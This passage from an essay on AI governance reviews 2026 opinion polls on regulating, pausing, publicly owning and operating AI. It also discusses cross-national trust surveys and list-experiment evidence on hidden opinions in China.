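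The American restriction on Fable 5 may have given Beijing a commercial argument as well. The State Council describes AI as "an international public good" and supports open-source models. The Cairo Review expects foreign governments and companies to find such models more attractive if Washington can suddenly limit access to American ones. Neither Beijing nor Washington can take away a copy that a government has already downloaded, though a Chinese model may come with censorship built in.

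## What opinion surveys show

Officials in Beijing, Abu Dhabi and Washington say they direct or fund AI for the good of their people. Surveys are the most direct way to find out whether the people accept this. Most recent polls are American, and many more of them are about whether the government should restrict AI companies than about whether it should own one or build models itself. A voter may want strict rules because she distrusts everyone who might run AI, including officials, so support for regulation does not imply support for state ownership.

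### Regulation

Americans favour stricter AI regulation in almost every poll. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. 68% answered "too little" and 8% "too much". Among Democrats, 80% said "too little", compared with 58% of Republicans, up five points for Republicans since Annenberg's late-winter survey. That earlier survey also asked who should lead on regulation, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and the rest were unsure.

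The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about specific rules in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted on 18 and 19 June. Of these, 89% supported making companies publish their safety tests, and 89% supported independent review before release. Letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk" had 81% support, with almost no difference between the parties. That is more power than either OpenAI's blueprint or Trump's June order would give the government. But Verasight did not specify who would make that finding or how serious the risk had to be, so respondents may have imagined very different powers.

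The public's priorities for AI also differ from those of many officials. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

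It is less clear how much people care. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a May Fox News poll called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Yet in a January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. These findings are compatible, because voters can sincerely call an issue urgent when asked about it and still base their vote on other issues, such as food prices.

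### A pause or a ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result does not show whether people wanted the pause, the ban or both.

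Within days, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico and found much less support. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% favoured a pause, 31% favoured continuing and 22% were undecided. The samples differed, but the choices offered probably mattered more. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, while Public First asked them to choose between a pause and continued work on stronger models. According to InternetUA, the second option came with the prospect of significant benefits.

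In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, asked 2,000 American adults to choose from several options for that development. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Because that figure combines support for a delay with support for a ban, it does not show that 64% want a ban.

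Most people seem to prefer something milder than either. In a July survey by Harvard CAPS and Harris, *Trump Approval Sees No Change at 42%*, two-thirds of voters wanted the United States to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the country had to develop it faster than China. A government could cite that poll to support a treaty that slows both countries or a national project that tries to gain a lead large enough to allow caution.

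Several of these polls appeared while researchers at leading laboratories were publicly warning about human extinction. Those warnings may have raised the level of concern, but they cannot explain all of it. As early as September 2023, 63% of voters in a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

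### Public ownership

Verasight's June survey also asked about Sanders's plan to put half of AI companies' shares into a public fund. It told a random half of respondents that "a Senator" had proposed the legislation and told the other half that Sanders had. The headline of The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) comes from the version without his name. A month later, CNBC asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, and just under a fifth said it was (Wilkins, *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*).

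| What people had to judge | Pollster, date and sample | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" proposes that AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund | Verasight, June 2026, 849 adults | 69% | 32% | Not offered |
| The same, with Sanders named | Verasight, June 2026, 841 adults | 64% | 36% | Not offered |
| The federal government owns part of US companies | CNBC, July 2026, 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 49% | 32% |

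The 50-point gap has several possible causes. Verasight asked about AI companies and a fund that belongs to "the American public", while CNBC asked about companies in general and the federal government. Verasight's respondents also had to take a side, whereas a third of CNBC's took neither. Verasight also did not mention that the fund would get half of the votes as well as half of the income, so people could say yes to a dividend without wanting officials to help run the companies.

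Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), conducted in August, gives a cleaner comparison because the same people answered both questions. It found that 56% disapproved of government stakes in companies in general. But when told that Intel would give the government 10% of its stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants, 43% of respondents were in favour and 38% against. Many people who reject public ownership in principle will apparently accept a particular deal in which taxpayers get something for their money. They do not necessarily want the government to keep the shares, since 43% wanted it to sell them as quickly as possible and 32% did not.

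Sanders's name seems to have made less difference than the description of the policy. The five-point gap between the versions with and without his name could be chance, since its margin of error is about five points given the group sizes and Verasight's weighting. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a larger drop among Republicans, from 59% without his name to 48% with it. Support for the unnamed version was 82% among Democrats and 77% among independents. The party results need some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the overall 69%, which they would produce only if roughly half the respondents were Republicans.

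Support is also lower when people pick policies from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes another survey that June, in which respondents ticked every AI policy they would ask their representatives to adopt. Only 39.9% ticked the most popular option, a tax to fund a dividend. This suggests that many of the 69% would not object to a public share but would not ask for one.

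### Government operation

Pollsters rarely ask whether the government should run AI itself. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) describes one exception, a September 2026 poll of Democratic voters commissioned by the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project. Far more respondents supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. The article reports large majorities for public healthcare and electricity and a slight majority for public railways, but does not report one for AI, which suggests that many voters were undecided. The think tank wants candidates to campaign for nationalisation. The poll also covered only one party's voters, so it cannot show what the whole country would accept.

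Voters support regulation of AI much more than government use of it. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. Yet more voters disapproved than approved of every government application she tested, and they were strongly sceptical of large contracts for law enforcement and immigration. An administration would be wrong to cite the 81% as a mandate for its own AI programme.

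Public distrust of technology companies coexists with distrust of the state. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters called big technology companies the greater threat to the country and 47% chose big government. In 2019 more had chosen big government, but in both years about half the voters saw the institution that a state AI programme would strengthen as the greater threat.

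### Party and trust in government

In Verasight's survey, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies. The Democrats' answer is surprising because a Republican administration was then in a public fight with Anthropic. It also contrasts with Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), a February survey in which Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that by May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Republicans were divided, while most Democrats and independents were sceptical.

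The results are compatible if people distinguish the right to decide from the ability to decide well. A Democrat may believe that the decision belongs to the government and still expect this government to get it wrong. Since Democrats and Republicans have swapped views on the government's competence, many answers probably depend on who is president. A laboratory that took ten years to build would take longer than two presidential terms, and its supporters and critics might change sides before it was finished.

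Party affiliation is only a rough measure of trust in government, however. To learn whether distrust of officials reduces support for a public fund, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both and publish how their answers relate. Verasight came close when it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a disputed model. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, but 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

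### Other countries, and experiments on oversight

Support for a pause is similar across several rich democracies. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, and InternetUA reports that 45% to 51% supported a pause in every country.

Trust in governments varies far more. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was 89% in India, 22% in Greece and 55% in the median country. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Belfield's allied partnership, in which the United States would make the main decisions, would therefore start with little public trust in many of the countries it needs.

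Trust also depends on the kind of public body. In a 17-country survey published in 2023, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland asked people whom they trusted to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. At least three-quarters had confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations, while about a third had little or none in governments or businesses. A state could draw on this confidence by placing its laboratory in a university or the army, although an army laboratory would probably be more secretive.

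Experiments can show which features of a system make people accept it. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) showed people in Britain pairs of imaginary AI systems for processing visas or parking permits. They randomly varied the systems' features, including accuracy, cost, the role of human officials and the involvement of a private company, to estimate the effect of each. People preferred systems that were accurate, transparent and open to appeal, and that involved no private company. They also generally preferred more human involvement, but did not want officials to have wide discretion over parking permits.

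These preferences fit several of the conditions in the liberal theories, especially public reasons and a way to challenge decisions. They also suggest that public operation can be an advantage in itself, which is unexpected given the answers to the general questions about government ownership. But a parking permit is a familiar service in which mistakes do little harm. Nobody has shown that people would make the same choices about a laboratory whose models could attack foreign computer networks.

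### Why trust in China is hard to read

Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, reported in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Some of that difference may be real, because many Chinese people have seen their incomes rise as new technology arrived. Some may come from censorship, since people hear less about failures. Some respondents may also hide their opinions from a stranger who could be working for the state.

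Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their opinions:

1. They randomly divide the respondents into two groups.
2. One group sees three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many of them he agrees with, not which ones.
3. The other group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party".
4. The difference between the groups' average answers estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.2, that share is 60%.

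Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used list experiments in an online survey in China to ask four common questions about support for the regime. Support was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick (2024) found that over 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They think even the lower figures may be too high, because some people will not trust the method to protect them.

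The method can also underestimate support. Timothy Frye and colleagues used it in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the direct answers. They concluded that most of his popularity was genuine. Their later tests with uncontroversial statements showed that people tend to undercount longer lists, which lowers the estimate even if nobody is lying. The gap in China may therefore be smaller than 25 points, though this bias is unlikely to account for all of it.

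None of these experiments concerned AI. People have little reason to lie about whether they trust chatbots, so Edelman's 72% may be a fairly accurate measure of attitudes to the technology. But asking about a national laboratory that the party leader had personally praised would be closer to asking about the party, and the answers would deserve the same doubt.

### Opinions about programmes nobody has seen

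Americans and Europeans can answer more freely, but most are judging a programme they have to imagine. One respondent who approves of a public AI fund may picture a yearly cheque, while another may picture a government that stops dangerous research. Either could change her mind after a missed payment or a stolen model. Apollo polled best around the Moon landing, when people could see what they had paid for. No state has yet shown its citizens a comparable result in frontier AI.

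Even settled opinions would establish only descriptive legitimacy. If 69% of voters approved of a national laboratory after watching it work for ten years, their approval would not have given it the right to spend those years reading the other 31%'s private messages.
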